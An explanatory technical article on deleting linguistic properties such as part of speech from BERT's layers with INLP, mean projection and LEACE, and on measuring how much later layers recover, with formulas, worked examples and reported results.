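# How much of a removed linguistic property later layers of a transformer can recover

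## What does it mean to delete a linguistic property from one layer?

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind most current language models, represents each word of a sentence as a vector (a long list of numbers) and recomputes that vector in a series of layers. A simple classifier can predict many grammatical properties from a single word's vector, and can usually predict whether the word is a noun or a verb. Researchers can delete such a property at one layer by editing the vectors so that the classifier fails, then let the remaining layers run as usual. Sometimes a new classifier, trained on the vectors of a later layer, succeeds again. This return of a deleted property is called recovery, and its extent depends on the property, the layer, and whether the word itself was in the input or hidden.

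How much later layers recover matters because researchers often delete a property to test whether a model uses it. A researcher might remove part of speech from one layer, for example, and check whether the model's predictions get worse. If they don't, the model may still use part of speech, because later layers may have rebuilt it. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn for a similar reason against concluding that the model doesn't use the property, since redundant copies of the information or other routes through the network can keep the behaviour intact.

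### From a sentence to a stack of vectors

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation. The model first splits a sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a starting vector. Each layer then uses two steps to turn every token's vector into a new vector of the same length.

The first step, attention, moves information between positions. An attention head computes three shorter vectors from each token's current vector: a query, a key and a value. It takes the dot product of one token's query with the key of every token in the sentence, scales the results, and turns them into positive weights that sum to one. The head's output for that token is the weighted sum of all the values. Several heads do this in parallel. If a head at a verb's position gives most of its weight to the subject,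 the verb's vector afterwards contains information computed from the subject's vector.

The second step is a feed-forward block, a small network with one hidden layer that applies the same weights at every position. Its input is the vector at a single position, so it cannot read the vectors of neighbouring words. It can only combine, in nonlinear ways, what is already in its input vector, including what attention has just added.

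Neither step replaces the old vector. Each adds its output to it, through what engineers call a residual connection. For the token at position $t$, layer $\ell$ computes

$$u_\ell^t = \mathrm{LayerNorm}\left(h_{\ell-1}^t + \mathrm{Attention}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}^1,\dots,h_{\ell-1}^T)^t\right)$$

$$h_\ell^t = \mathrm{LayerNorm}\left(u_\ell^t + \mathrm{FeedForward}_\ell(u_\ell^t)\right)$$

where $h_{\ell-1}^t$ is the vector from the layer below, $T$ is the number of tokens, and LayerNorm rescales the numbers in a vector to a standard range. The attention term depends on all $T$ vectors and the feed-forward term on one. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, draw the consequence that information, once some layer has added it, persists until another layer actively removes it. They had GPT-style models in mind and left normalisation out of the account.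 In the original design the sum goes through LayerNorm after each step, so the old vector travels upward rescaled, though still without any need for a layer to recompute it.

BERT is the transformer on which researchers have measured recovery most directly. Devlin, Chang and colleagues released it in two sizes in *BERT* (2018). The smaller, BERT-base, has 12 layers, 12 attention heads per layer, vectors of 768 numbers and 110 million parameters. Attention in BERT runs in both directions, so a word's vector can draw on the words before and after it, whereas in GPT-style models it can draw only on those before. Each token's starting vector is the sum of learned vectors for its identity, its position and which of two input sentences it belongs to.

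Devlin and colleagues trained BERT mainly to fill in missing words. They picked 15% of the tokens at random, then replaced 80% of those with a placeholder called the mask token, replaced 10% with random tokens, and left 10% unchanged. BERT had to predict the original token at each picked position from the final vector at that position.

This training method lets researchers study a word in two settings. In the non-masked setting the word stays visible in the input, while in the masked setting the mask token replaces it and the rest of the sentence is unchanged. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, found that BERT-base predicted the right word 94% of the time when the word was visible and 57% of the time when it was masked. A visible word's starting vector already identifies the word, which is enough to determine the part of speech of *the*, but not of *repair*, which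 can be a noun or a verb. The mask token's starting vector is the same whatever word it hides, so any information about the missing word's category that later appears in the vector at that position must have come from the other tokens through attention.

### The properties

Researchers have deleted five linguistic properties from BERT's layers and then looked for them in later layers. Here is a sentence with all five tagged by hand.

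| Word | Coarse part of speech | Named-entity type | Phrase starts here | Phrase ends here | Grammatical number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | determiner | none | yes | no | – |
| engineers | noun | none | no | yes | plural |
| from | adposition | none | yes | no | – |
| Oslo | noun | place | yes | yes | singular |
| repair | verb | none | yes | no | plural |
| the | determiner | none | yes | no | – |
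| old | adjective | none | no | no | – |
| bridge | noun | none | no | yes | singular |

Coarse part of speech sorts words into 12 broad classes. Named-entity type marks the names of entities such as people, places and organisations. The data that Elazar and colleagues used has 19 entity labels, including one for words outside any name. Phrase start and phrase end are separate yes-or-no properties. In *from Oslo*, *from* starts the whole phrase, and *Oslo* both starts and ends a one-word noun phrase.

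Grammatical number is singular or plural, and in English a present-tense verb must agree in number with its subject. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) studies number because of this agreement. A model needs the number of *engineers* to choose between *repair* and *repairs*, and in this example a singular noun, *Oslo*, stands between the subject and the verb.

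### Reading a property with a linear probe

A linear probe is a classifier that a researcher trains to predict a property from the vectors of one layer. The model stays frozen; only the probe learns. For a two-valued property such as number, Lasri and colleagues define it as

$$p(\text{singular} \mid h) = \sigma(\theta^\top h + b)$$

The probe multiplies each of the 768 numbers in $h$ by a learned weight in $\theta$ and adds up the results plus a constant $b$. The function $\sigma$ then converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1. $\theta$ is a direction in a space of 768 dimensions, and how far a vector extends along it determines the answer. For a property with more than two labels, the probe learns one such weighted sum per label and picks the label with the highest score. Linear probes are old and simple but still in use. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) applies them to individual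 layers of modern language models to look for features such as plural and past tense.

Original decodability is the accuracy of such a probe on a layer of the unedited model. This accuracy is hard to interpret by itself, so researchers usually compare it with the majority baseline, the accuracy of always guessing the most frequent label. A probe can still reach that baseline when the vectors contain no information about the label. Elazar and colleagues report the following percentages for the last layer of BERT-base.

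| Property | Labels | Majority baseline | Probe, word visible | Probe, word masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse part of speech | 12 | 31.8 | 92.3 | 84.4 |
| Named-entity type | 19 | 86.1 | 93.5 | 90.7 |
| Phrase start | 2 | 59.3 | 85.1 | 85.5 |
| Phrase end | 2 | 58.5 | 83.1 | 83.2 |

Named-entity type has the highest accuracy in the table but the smallest gain over guessing. Most words aren't part of a name, so guessing "none" every time scores 86%, and the probe adds about 7 points. For part of speech, the probe adds about 60. Masking the word lowers the part-of-speech probe's accuracy by 8 points but doesn't lower the phrase-boundary probes' accuracy, presumably because phrase boundaries depend more on the surrounding words than on the word itself. Grammatical number isn't in the table because Lasri and colleagues measured it differently, as the share of uncertainty that a probe removes.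 For unmasked nouns and verbs, that share was close to 100% at every layer.

One reason to restrict the probe to linear functions is that a more flexible classifier, though it would score higher, might learn the task by itself. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews a test of this by Hewitt and Liang, who gave words arbitrary labels that a probe could only memorise. Nonlinear probes did nearly as well on these labels as on the real ones, but linear probes mostly did not, so a linear probe's accuracy is better evidence of what the vectors encode. However, a linear probe can miss things. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) cites nonlinear probes that recover syntactic structure more accurately than comparable linear ones, and concludes that a linear probe's failure does not show that the structure is absent.

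*Beyond Decodability* (2026) notes that a classifier for grammatical category may rely mainly on word identity and predict the category correctly as a result. So "the part-of-speech information in layer 5" means whatever in that layer's vectors lets a linear classifier predict part-of-speech tags. Deleting it may remove more or less than what a linguist means by part of speech.

### Readable is not the same as used

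Researchers train a probe on vectors that the model has already produced, and this procedure does not test whether any later layer uses the directions the probe finds. Belinkov describes an experiment in which Ravichander and others, including himself, trained models on data where every example had the same value for some property, so knowing the property could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict it from the models' vectors.

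Lasri and colleagues call an encoding functional if the model relies on it for its predictions, and spurious if a probe can extract it but the model does not rely on it. On their account, being extractable is necessary but not sufficient for being used. BERT's encoding of phrase boundaries seems to be spurious. A probe on the last layer predicts phrase starts with 85% accuracy, yet when Elazar and colleagues deleted the property from that layer, BERT's accuracy at predicting words it could see went from 94.0% to 94.2%. Deleting coarse part of speech lowered that accuracy by 32 points. Across the six properties they compared, which also included finer part-of-speech tags and dependency labels, probe accuracy did not correlate with the damage from deletion.

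Six properties is a small sample for a correlation, and the phrase-boundary result covers only one layer. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may process phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer use them by the last one. That is one reason to delete the information from an earlier layer and track what happens in later layers.

### The experiment

Each measurement involves two layers. The researcher edits the vectors of the removal layer, $i$, then looks for the property again in the probed layer, $j$, which comes later.

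1. Encode: run sentences through the model up to layer $i$ and collect the vectors.
2. Delete: apply an edit to those vectors after which a linear classifier can do little better than the majority baseline. They used iterative nullspace projection (INLP), and LEACE is a newer alternative.
3. Continue: feed the edited vectors into layer $i+1$ and run the remaining layers with their weights unchanged.
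4. Probe again: train a new linear probe on each layer after $i$ and record its accuracy.

BERT-base's 12 layers allow 66 such pairs of $i$ and $j$ for each property, in each of the masked and non-masked settings.

The last step requires new probes because a later layer might encode the property along different directions from the ones the edit removed. A probe trained on the unedited model would still read the old directions, so a recovered property would appear to be lost.

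The residual connections after layer $i$ carry forward the edited vector, so later layers receive no copy of the word's original vector. But the sentence is unchanged, and the edit removes one property while leaving most other facts about the words in place. Elazar and colleagues also left the vectors of BERT's special tokens, such as the one that opens every input, unedited. If a probe at layer $j$ succeeds, the layers between $i$ and $j$ have made the property linearly readable again from the information that remains.

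Suppose that a linear probe at some layer $j$ originally decodes part of speech with 90% accuracy, and that the majority baseline is 32%. After deletion at layer $i$, a new linear probe at layer $j$ would show full recovery if it scored 90% again, no recovery if it scored 32%, and partial recovery if it scored 61%, which is halfway between. In slides for a 2021 talk on the work, Elazar and colleagues called the two extremes reversible and irreversible removal. BERT comes near both, depending on the layer and on whether the word is masked.

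Probe scores after deletion have to be compared with the unedited model's scores at layer $j$, the probed layer, not at layer $i$. Decodability varies between layers even without deletion. For instance, a masked word's part of speech is much easier to decode near the top of BERT than near the bottom. A score of 60% after deletion could therefore mean nearly full recovery at a low layer but far from full recovery at a high one. A score at the baseline shows only that a linear probe can't decode the property. A nonlinear classifier, or the model's own later layers, may still be able to use it.

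## How is the property removed, and what does the removal leave behind?

Researchers delete a property from a layer by projection. They choose a direction in the space of vectors and subtract from each vector the part that lies along it. If $w$ is a vector of length 1 pointing in that direction, the edit is

$$x' = x - (w^\top x)\,w$$

Every edited vector has a zero component along $w$, so a linear probe cannot use that direction. The hard part is finding the directions that carry the property. Researchers have used INLP, mean projection and LEACE to do this on BERT.

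Suppose, in a two-dimensional example, that nouns at some layer average $(2,1)$, that verbs average $(-2,-1)$, and that a researcher removes the direction $(2,1)$. A noun at $(3,1)$ has a dot product of 7 with $(2,1)$, whose squared length is 5, so the part to subtract is $\tfrac{7}{5}(2,1) = (2.8, 1.4)$. The noun moves to $(0.2,-0.4)$. A verb at $(-1,-1)$ moves to the same point, so no classifier can now tell these two words apart. Both class means move to the origin, and all the words now lie on the line through it perpendicular to $(2,1)$.

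### INLP: one classifier after another

*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced INLP, a method that works in rounds, mainly to remove gender from word vectors.

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property. Its weights form a matrix $W$ with one row per label, and its scores for a vector $x$ are $Wx$ plus constants.
2. Find the nullspace of $W$, which is the set of all vectors with $Wx = 0$. Movement within the nullspace has no effect on the scores.
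3. Project every vector onto the nullspace. The classifier now gives the same scores to every word and has become useless.
4. Train a new classifier on the projected vectors and return to step 2. Stop when a new classifier can't beat the majority baseline.

In their experiments on BERT, Elazar and colleagues stopped when the latest classifier came within one percentage point of the baseline on held-out data.

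One round is rarely enough, because several directions can each carry part of the property. In the two-number example, the first classifier might use only the horizontal coordinate, which separates the class means $(2,1)$ and $(-2,-1)$ well enough. Removing that coordinate leaves the means at $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$, so a second classifier can use the vertical coordinate. Removing that one too puts every word at the origin, which destroys all the information in the vectors. Removing only the direction $(2,1)$ would also have made the means equal, but it would have preserved each word's position along the perpendicular direction.

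BERT has 768 dimensions, which leaves more room for waste, but the method still wastes many of them. Each round can remove as many directions as the property has labels. To clear BERT's last layer with the words visible, Elazar and colleagues removed 264 directions for coarse part of speech, 133 for named-entity type, 36 for phrase start and 22 for phrase end. Removing the 41 dependency labels, which name a word's grammatical relation to another word (such as subject or object), took 738 directions. The researchers therefore tested recovery only on the other four properties, which they could remove without losing most of the dimensions.

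### Mean projection and the theorem behind it

The trouble comes partly from INLP's classifier, normally a support vector machine, which picks the direction with the widest gap between two classes. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) point out in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* that only the words nearest the gap determine that direction. Most of the words in the two classes may differ along another direction, and the projection then leaves that difference in place.

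Their alternative, mean projection, uses all the words. For two classes with means $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$, the direction to remove is simply

$$w = \mu_+ - \mu_-$$

scaled to length 1. In the example this is $(4,2)$, the same direction as $(2,1)$. On word vectors, one such projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as the 10 to 15 that INLP needed. With more than two labels, a common version removes one direction per label, running from the mean of all the other words to the mean of the words with that label.

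INLP did better than mean projection on some secondary measures. For example, similarities between word vectors correlated more strongly with human similarity ratings after INLP (0.489) than after mean projection (0.373). This advantage disappeared when Haghighatkhah and colleagues followed mean projection with some random projections. INLP's later rounds apparently acted much like random deletions, which happened to help on those measures.

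Why should equal means be enough? A layer's vectors are linearly guarded for a property if no linear classifier can predict the property from them better than a constant guess. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved that this holds exactly when every label has the same mean vector. Write $X$ for a vector drawn at random from the layer, $Z$ for its label, and $L$ for the loss that penalises wrong predictions. For any linear classifier with weights $W$ and constants $b$,

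$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(b+WX,\,Z)\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_Z\big[L(b+W\,\mathbb{E}[X\mid Z],\,Z)\big] \;=\; \mathbb{E}_Z\big[L(b+W\,\mathbb{E}[X],\,Z)\big]$$

The inequality follows from Jensen's inequality. If the loss is convex, the average loss over the nouns is at least the loss at their average score, and a linear classifier's average score over the nouns is its score for the mean noun vector. The equality holds because all the class means are equal. The right-hand side is the loss of a classifier that gives every word the same scores, so no linear classifier can do better than a constant one.

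For the other half of the proof, suppose the mean noun differs from the mean of the other words. Starting from the best constant guess, we can then lower the average loss by slightly raising the noun score for words that lie further in the direction of the mean noun. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers, the derivative of the loss at the best constant guess is proportional to the difference between the two means, so it is zero only if they are equal.

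The theorem covers convex losses, which don't include raw accuracy. Take three nouns at $1$, $1$ and $-2$ on a line and three verbs at $-1$, $-1$ and $2$. Both classes average zero, yet the rule "noun if positive" gets four of the six right, against a baseline of three. One outlier in each class cancels the difference between the averages, but most of the words still show it. Haghighatkhah and colleagues concede this weakness in mean projection. Recovery studies report accuracies, so a probe that scores slightly above the baseline straight after removal doesn't contradict the theorem.

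### LEACE

Many edits make the class means equal, including the crude one that sets every vector to zero. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the one that does so with the smallest average squared change to the vectors. It needs no training rounds, only averages and covariances:

$$r(x) = x - A^{+} P A\,(x - \mu)$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of all the vectors. $A$ is the whitening matrix, computed from the vectors' covariances, and $A^{+}$ reverses its effect. $P$ is an orthogonal projection onto the directions in which the whitened vectors correlate with the labels.

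The formula has three stages, read from right to left. Whitening centres the vectors and rescales them so that they vary equally in all directions. Projection picks out the part of each whitened vector that correlates with the property. Unwhitening returns that part to the original scale, and the edit subtracts it from $x$.

In the two-number example, LEACE removes the same direction as mean projection but moves the words onto a different line. Suppose that nouns and verbs are equally common and that, within each class, the first coordinate has variance 4, the second has variance 1, and the two are uncorrelated. Both edits move every word parallel to $(2,1)$ and send both class means to the origin. Mean projection moves the noun at $(3,1)$ to $(0.2,-0.4)$, on the line perpendicular to $(2,1)$. LEACE moves it a shorter distance, to $(0.5,-0.25)$. Over all the words, the average squared change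 is 7.5 for LEACE and 8.4 for mean projection. The class means can be made equal by moving the words onto any of several lines, and LEACE uses that freedom to preserve more of the original variation.

### How much else each method destroys

INLP removed far more dimensions than LEACE when Belrose and colleagues repeated the part-of-speech experiment on BERT-base, with 18 tags and visible words, editing one layer at a time. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions, nearly half the space, and a classifier still beat the majority baseline. LEACE removed 17. It needs to remove at most one dimension fewer than the number of labels, because the differences between 18 means span at most 17 dimensions.

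Removing a dimension that the model doesn't use does no harm, so Elazar and colleagues added two controls. The random-direction control removes the same number of directions, chosen at random. If this hurts the model's predictions as much as the real edit does, we can't infer anything about the property from the damage. The gold-label control restores the property by attaching to each edited vector a learned code of 32 numbers for the word's correct label, then retraining the output layer. If accuracy recovers, the missing property can explain the drop; otherwise, the edit must have removed other information too.

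Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) ran both controls for all three methods in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*. The percentages below are BERT's accuracy at predicting visible words, which is 94.1% without any edit.

| Property | Method | Directions removed | Property removed | Random directions removed | Gold labels added back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
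| Dependency labels (41) | INLP | 779 | 8.7 | 4.7 | 87.1 |
| | Mean projection | 41 | 79.5 | 94.0 | 96.8 |
| | LEACE | 41 | 86.8 | 93.7 | 96.6 |
| Fine part of speech (45) | INLP | 765 | 14.6 | 4.9 | 92.2 |
| | Mean projection | 45 | 65.4 | 93.9 | 96.8 |
| | LEACE | 45 | 71.0 | 94.0 | 96.8 |
| Coarse part of speech (12) | INLP | 240 | 73.0 | 90.2 | 96.6 |
| | Mean projection | 12 | 86.9 | 94.1 | 96.8 |
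| | LEACE | 12 | 90.2 | 94.0 | 96.8 |

With mean projection and LEACE, removing the property always hurt more than removing random directions, which had almost no effect. With INLP, removing random directions did more damage than the targeted edit for dependency labels and fine part of speech, so an experimenter couldn't attribute any of the loss in those two cases to the property.

The control probably contributes to the failure as well. INLP's directions overlap. In the masked setting, Dobrzeniecka and colleagues removed 738 of them for dependency labels, but the number of independent dimensions in the data fell by only 425. Random directions rarely overlap this way, so removing 779 of them would eliminate all 768 dimensions of the space. The original study's results also fit this explanation. INLP needed only 585 directions for fine part of speech there, and removing 585 random ones left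 BERT with an accuracy of 56.5%, compared with 4.9% after removing 765 in the rerun. For coarse part of speech, INLP's directions overlap little (removing 240 eliminates 210 dimensions when the words are masked), and INLP passes the test.

The gold-label results are easier to interpret. Accuracy above 94.1% is expected because the correct labels add information and the output layer gets extra training. When Elazar and colleagues added labels to unedited vectors, accuracy rose by 3 to 4 points, so full restoration means roughly 97 or 98%. Mean projection and LEACE come close to that for every property, but INLP does so only for coarse part of speech and stays about 10 points short for dependency labels. The published figures come from single runs, though Dobrzeniecka and colleagues report getting similar results when they repeated some of them.

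Both controls concern word prediction, but INLP's damage can also affect recovery. If INLP removes part of speech along with 200 dimensions of other information, a later probe may fail because the edit destroyed clues that BERT could otherwise have used. Low recovery after INLP is therefore weaker evidence that later layers can't recover a property than low recovery after LEACE would be. Of the three properties, this concern is smallest for coarse part of speech, where INLP passes both controls.

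### What a linear edit leaves behind

Two classes can have equal means and still differ. Suppose that after the projection, nouns lie far from the origin on both sides while verbs lie close to it. No linear rule beats guessing, but a classifier that can compute distance from the origin separates them easily. After 35 rounds of INLP on real word vectors, Ravfogel and colleagues found that linear accuracy for gender had fallen from 100% to 49.3%, while a small neural network with one hidden layer still got 85.0%. After mean projection, such a network got 81.6%. BERT's feed-forward blocks are also networks of this kind, so they may be able to convert the remaining nonlinear traces into a form that a linear probe can detect. High accuracy at a later layer therefore doesn't by itself show that BERT recomputed the property from context.

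An edit that appears to remove a property can leave much of it usable. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) gives an example from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. In its dataset, the correct answer depends on exactly two features: the relation between two phrases, such as *dog* and *animal*, and whether the context allows a step to the more general phrase. For example, "I have a dog" implies "I have an animal", but "I don't have a dog" doesn't imply "I don't have an animal". The experimenters applied INLP to the vector that feeds directly into the model's final classifier. Removing either feature, or both, barely changed the accuracy of the models that did best on the task.

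They then removed the correct answer itself. In one version of RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, a linear probe's accuracy at predicting the answer fell from 78% to 41%, but the model's own accuracy fell only from 79.8% to 78.2%. In a version fine-tuned differently, the same operation lowered the model's accuracy by 16.5 points. The paper attributes the small drop in the first version to highly redundant vectors and to INLP removing too few directions when a property has only two or three labels. A nonlinear readout of the kind just described may also have contributed.

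In a recovery experiment, a probe can therefore fall to the baseline at layer $i$ while the next stage of the model still receives nearly all the information it uses. If a probe then succeeds at layer $i+1$, the property may never have been removed. The experiment also weakens the earlier evidence that BERT doesn't use phrase boundaries at its last layer. Phrase start and phrase end have two labels each, and INLP removed only a few dozen directions for them. Comparison with random removal can't show whether BERT uses these boundaries, because deleting so few random directions hardly ever changes anything.

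A linear edit can also remove the wrong features. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that a classifier may rely on features that merely correlate with a property, even when the property's own features would give perfect accuracy. Suppose the first number in each vector encodes part of speech, positive for nouns and negative for verbs, and the second encodes position in the sentence, positive for late words and negative for early ones. Two nouns are at $(1,1)$ and $(5,-1)$, and two verbs are at $(-1,-1)$ and $(-5,1)$. The first number alone separates the nouns from the verbs perfectly, but the nearest words are then only 1 unit from the boundary. Weighting both numbers equally puts the nearest words 1.41 units away, so training a support vector machine, which maximizes this distance, produces the equally weighted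 classifier.

INLP would now remove the direction $(1,1)$. This moves the noun from $(5,-1)$ to $(3,-3)$ and the verb from $(-5,1)$ to $(-3,3)$. The two vectors still differ in part of speech, and the edit has also changed their information about position in the sentence. Kumar and colleagues show that further rounds can't undo this mixing and that enough rounds can destroy all the information in the vectors. Their proof assumes two labels and cleanly separated features, which BERT's vectors may not have. But in their experiments on trained text classifiers, INLP destroyed more of the features needed for the main task as the correlation between that task and the unwanted property grew.

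Mean projection would do better in this example. The class means are $(3,0)$ and $(-3,0)$, so it removes the first number and leaves the second untouched. It loses this advantage when a feature correlates with the property on average. For instance, English nouns often follow *the*, so a record of the previous word partly predicts whether a word is a noun. Mean projection and LEACE both make the class means equal, which leaves no coordinate correlated with the labels, so both have to remove the part of that record that predicts nouns.

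Correlated features can thus make a recovery score too low or too high. The score is too low if the edit also removes features that later layers would have used to rebuild the property. It is too high if a later probe succeeds by using a correlated feature that has become linearly readable again.

Finally, how well an edit works depends on the data it was fitted on. Ravfogel and colleagues note that guardedness holds for a dataset as a whole and can fail within a part of it. For example, gender may be hidden across a set of biographies but still detectable among those of nurses. An edit can fail more badly on new data. Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Representation Alignment by Token-Level Optimal Transport in a Language-Agnostic Space*, used LEACE to remove information about a sentence's language from the vectors of three multilingual models. They fitted it on 12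 languages and then trained new linear classifiers on edited vectors from a different collection of texts. For six languages outside the fitting data, the classifiers were still right almost 100% of the time. Even for the 12 fitted languages, they were right around 50 to 80% of the time, which Yamamoto and colleagues attribute partly to the change of text and partly to the classifiers' small training set.

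An edit also goes out of date when the model's vectors change. After one model was trained further, Yamamoto and colleagues refitted LEACE and found that the directions it used had turned by 40 degrees on average. Editing an early layer changes the vectors that reach later ones, so concept scrubbing, which applies LEACE at every layer, has to fit each edit to the output of the layers already edited.

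A recovery experiment can avoid counting leftover information as recovered by training a new probe at the removal layer and testing it on sentences not used to fit the edit. If that probe scores 50% for coarse part of speech and the baseline is 32%, 18 points of any later recovery were never lost. In Dobrzeniecka and colleagues' tests with visible words, a new probe scored 33.9% after INLP, 24.1% after mean projection and 25.9% after LEACE, so very little remained for a linear probe to find on text similar to the fitting data.

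## How is recovery measured, and how much did BERT recover?

Elazar and colleagues measured recovery in BERT-base with matrices. The cell in row $i$ and column $j$ gives the accuracy of a new linear probe at a later layer $j$ after they deleted the property at layer $i$. They made two matrices for each of four properties, one with the words visible and one with the words masked.

### Filling in the matrix

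For example, the researchers filled row 5 for coarse part of speech, with the words visible, by fitting a single INLP projection to the vectors at layer 5. They trained it on 100,000 random tokens from an English treebank, a collection of sentences annotated with their grammar. The edited run produces vectors at layers 6 to 12, so the row's seven cells differ only in which layer is probed. A row therefore shows how decodability changes across the layers after the removal, while a column compares different removal layers with the original decodability fixed. Row 1 has eleven cells, and row 11 has one because only layer 12 comes after it.

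The data for named-entity type, phrase start and phrase end came from OntoNotes, an English corpus annotated with names and phrase structure. Elazar and colleagues left out dependency labels and fine part of speech because INLP had to remove too many dimensions. With the words masked, INLP removed 820 directions for dependency labels at the last layer and 675 for fine part of speech, in a space of 768 dimensions. BERT then predicted 4.67% of the words correctly after the dependency edit and the same share after removing 820 random directions, so both edits had in effect emptied the vectors. A probe in a later layer would then measure what BERT can do with blank vectors, not whether it can rebuild one missing property.

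Elazar and colleagues left the special tokens unedited because they hadn't fitted INLP to them. By layer 5, these tokens have gathered information from the words through five rounds of attention. Later layers can read from them, so a little of the original information may get past the edit. The researchers didn't test how much of the recovery comes from these tokens.

The masked setting has a larger ambiguity. Elazar and colleagues fitted the projection only to vectors at masked positions, but they don't specify whether they edited only the masked word's vector or those of its visible neighbours too. If they edited only the masked word's vector, the next layer's attention could bring the removed information back from its neighbours, so low recovery would be quite surprising. If they edited every word's vector, the neighbours lost some information too, but perhaps not their own part of speech,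 because a projection fitted to masked positions may not match the directions that encode the property in visible words.

A recovery matrix also needs its diagonal, the accuracy of a new probe at the removal layer. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, shows why. Jiang trained small sequence models on artificial tasks, such as tracking how deeply the brackets in a string are nested, and then removed the single direction that a probe had found. In a transformer trained on brackets, a new probe at the same layer scored 1.000 both before and after the edit. In a different kind of model, trained to track whether a string so far contains an odd or even number of ones, the scores were 0.987 before and 0.988 after. Removing every direction that the probe used didn't help.

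Jiang explains this with a vector that holds the same label twice, $h = (y, y)$. If the first probe uses the first number, removing it leaves $(0, y)$, and a new probe can read the label from the second number without any loss. In a recovery matrix, this kind of edit would produce full "recovery" in every cell, although the property was never fully removed. INLP's repeated rounds guard against this, so the diagonal of Elazar and colleagues' matrices should be within about a point of the majority baseline, at least for a linear probe.

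### From accuracy to recovered fraction

Raw accuracies are hard to compare across properties or layers. The recovered fraction corrects for the accuracy that guessing would give and for what was readable originally:

$$r_{ij} = \frac{a_{ij} - m}{a_j - m}$$

Here $a_{ij}$ is the accuracy of the new probe at layer $j$ after removal at layer $i$, $a_j$ is the original decodability at layer $j$, and $m$ is the majority baseline. The fraction is 0 if the probe does no better than guessing and 1 if it does as well as it did in the unedited model. Elazar and colleagues report several of their results as drops in accuracy, $d = a_j - a_{ij}$, which convert directly:

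$$r_{ij} = 1 - \frac{d}{a_j - m}$$

If a probe at the last layer scores 88% after removal, with the words visible, the recovered fraction is 93% for coarse part of speech but only 26% for named-entity type, which has a baseline of 86%. Drops in accuracy are equally misleading. The table shows what a 5-point drop would mean at the last layer.

| Property | Range between guessing and original decodability, visible | Same, masked | Recovered fraction after a 5-point drop, visible | Same, masked |
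|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse part of speech | 60.6 points | 52.6 points | 92% | 91% |
| Named-entity type | 7.4 points | 4.6 points | 33% | below 0 |
| Phrase start | 25.9 points | 26.3 points | 81% | 81% |
| Phrase end | 24.6 points | 24.7 points | 80% | 80% |

A heat map of raw accuracies would therefore make named-entity type look almost unharmed even in cells where BERT had recovered none of it.

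The fraction can fall slightly below 0, since a probe that finds no useful information may do worse on new sentences than always predicting the most common label. This usually means no recovery. With two labels, though, an accuracy far below 50% is informative. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, Rupa and Andy (2026) trained language models so that a probe could no longer separate memorised passages from paraphrases. Probes fitted afterwards sometimes got nearly every label wrong, so reversing their predictions would have made them nearly perfect. Rupa and Andy therefore use the accuracy or one minus the accuracy, whichever is higher. A cell for phrase start or phrase end would need to be scored the same way if its accuracy fell well below 50%.

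Replacing $m$ with the accuracy of a new probe at the removal layer would also subtract whatever survived the edit. This makes little difference for part of speech. With the 33.9% accuracy that Dobrzeniecka and colleagues measured after INLP, the recovered fraction would fall from 79% to 78%.

### Visible words: high recovery after early removal

When the words were visible, BERT recovered most of the part-of-speech information that Elazar and colleagues removed from any of its first seven layers. Probes at later layers scored between 5.72 and 12.69 points below their original accuracy. BERT recovered less when the information was removed after layer 7, with accuracy drops of between 16.57 and 46.39 points.

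To convert these drops into recovered fractions, we need each probed layer's original decodability, which is 92.34% at the last layer. Elazar and colleagues also report that it was above 80% at every layer, so the true values for the other layers probably lie between the last two columns below, or a little above the higher one.

| Removal layer | Drop in points | Recovered fraction if $a_j$ = 92.34% | Recovered fraction if $a_j$ = 80% |
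|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 5.72 to 12.69 | 91% to 79% | 88% to 74% |
| After 7 | 16.57 to 46.39 | 73% to 23% | 66% to 4% |

The choice of denominator makes little difference to the first row. After early removal, BERT recovered at least about three quarters of what was readable before. The worst case after late removal is much less certain, and recovery there might be nearly a quarter or close to nothing.

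Elazar and colleagues don't specify which cells the ranges cover, and this second uncertainty matters more. Removal from the first seven layers accounts for 56 of the matrix's 66 cells, and removal from layers 8 to 11 accounts for the other 10. If the first range covers all 56, it includes cells where the probe is one layer after the removal, such as removal at layer 3 and probing at layer 4. A single layer would then be enough to recover three quarters or more of the property. If the range covers only the last column, recovery may have taken from five to eleven layers.

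The same uncertainty affects the comparison between early and late removal. After an edit at layer 3, the property has nine layers in which to return, but after an edit at layer 11 it has only one, so late removal might look worse simply because fewer layers remain. Comparing cells at equal distances would test this, for instance removal at 3 and probing at 4 against removal at 10 and probing at 11. If the ranges cover every cell, they already rule out this explanation, because every one-layer step in the lower part then shows a smaller drop than any cell in the upper part. If they cover only the last column, the number of remaining layers could still explain much of the difference.

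Elazar and colleagues describe each drop as relative to regular probing "of that layer", and they refer to subsequent layers in the plural. This wording is consistent with the ranges covering every cell, but doesn't prove that they do.

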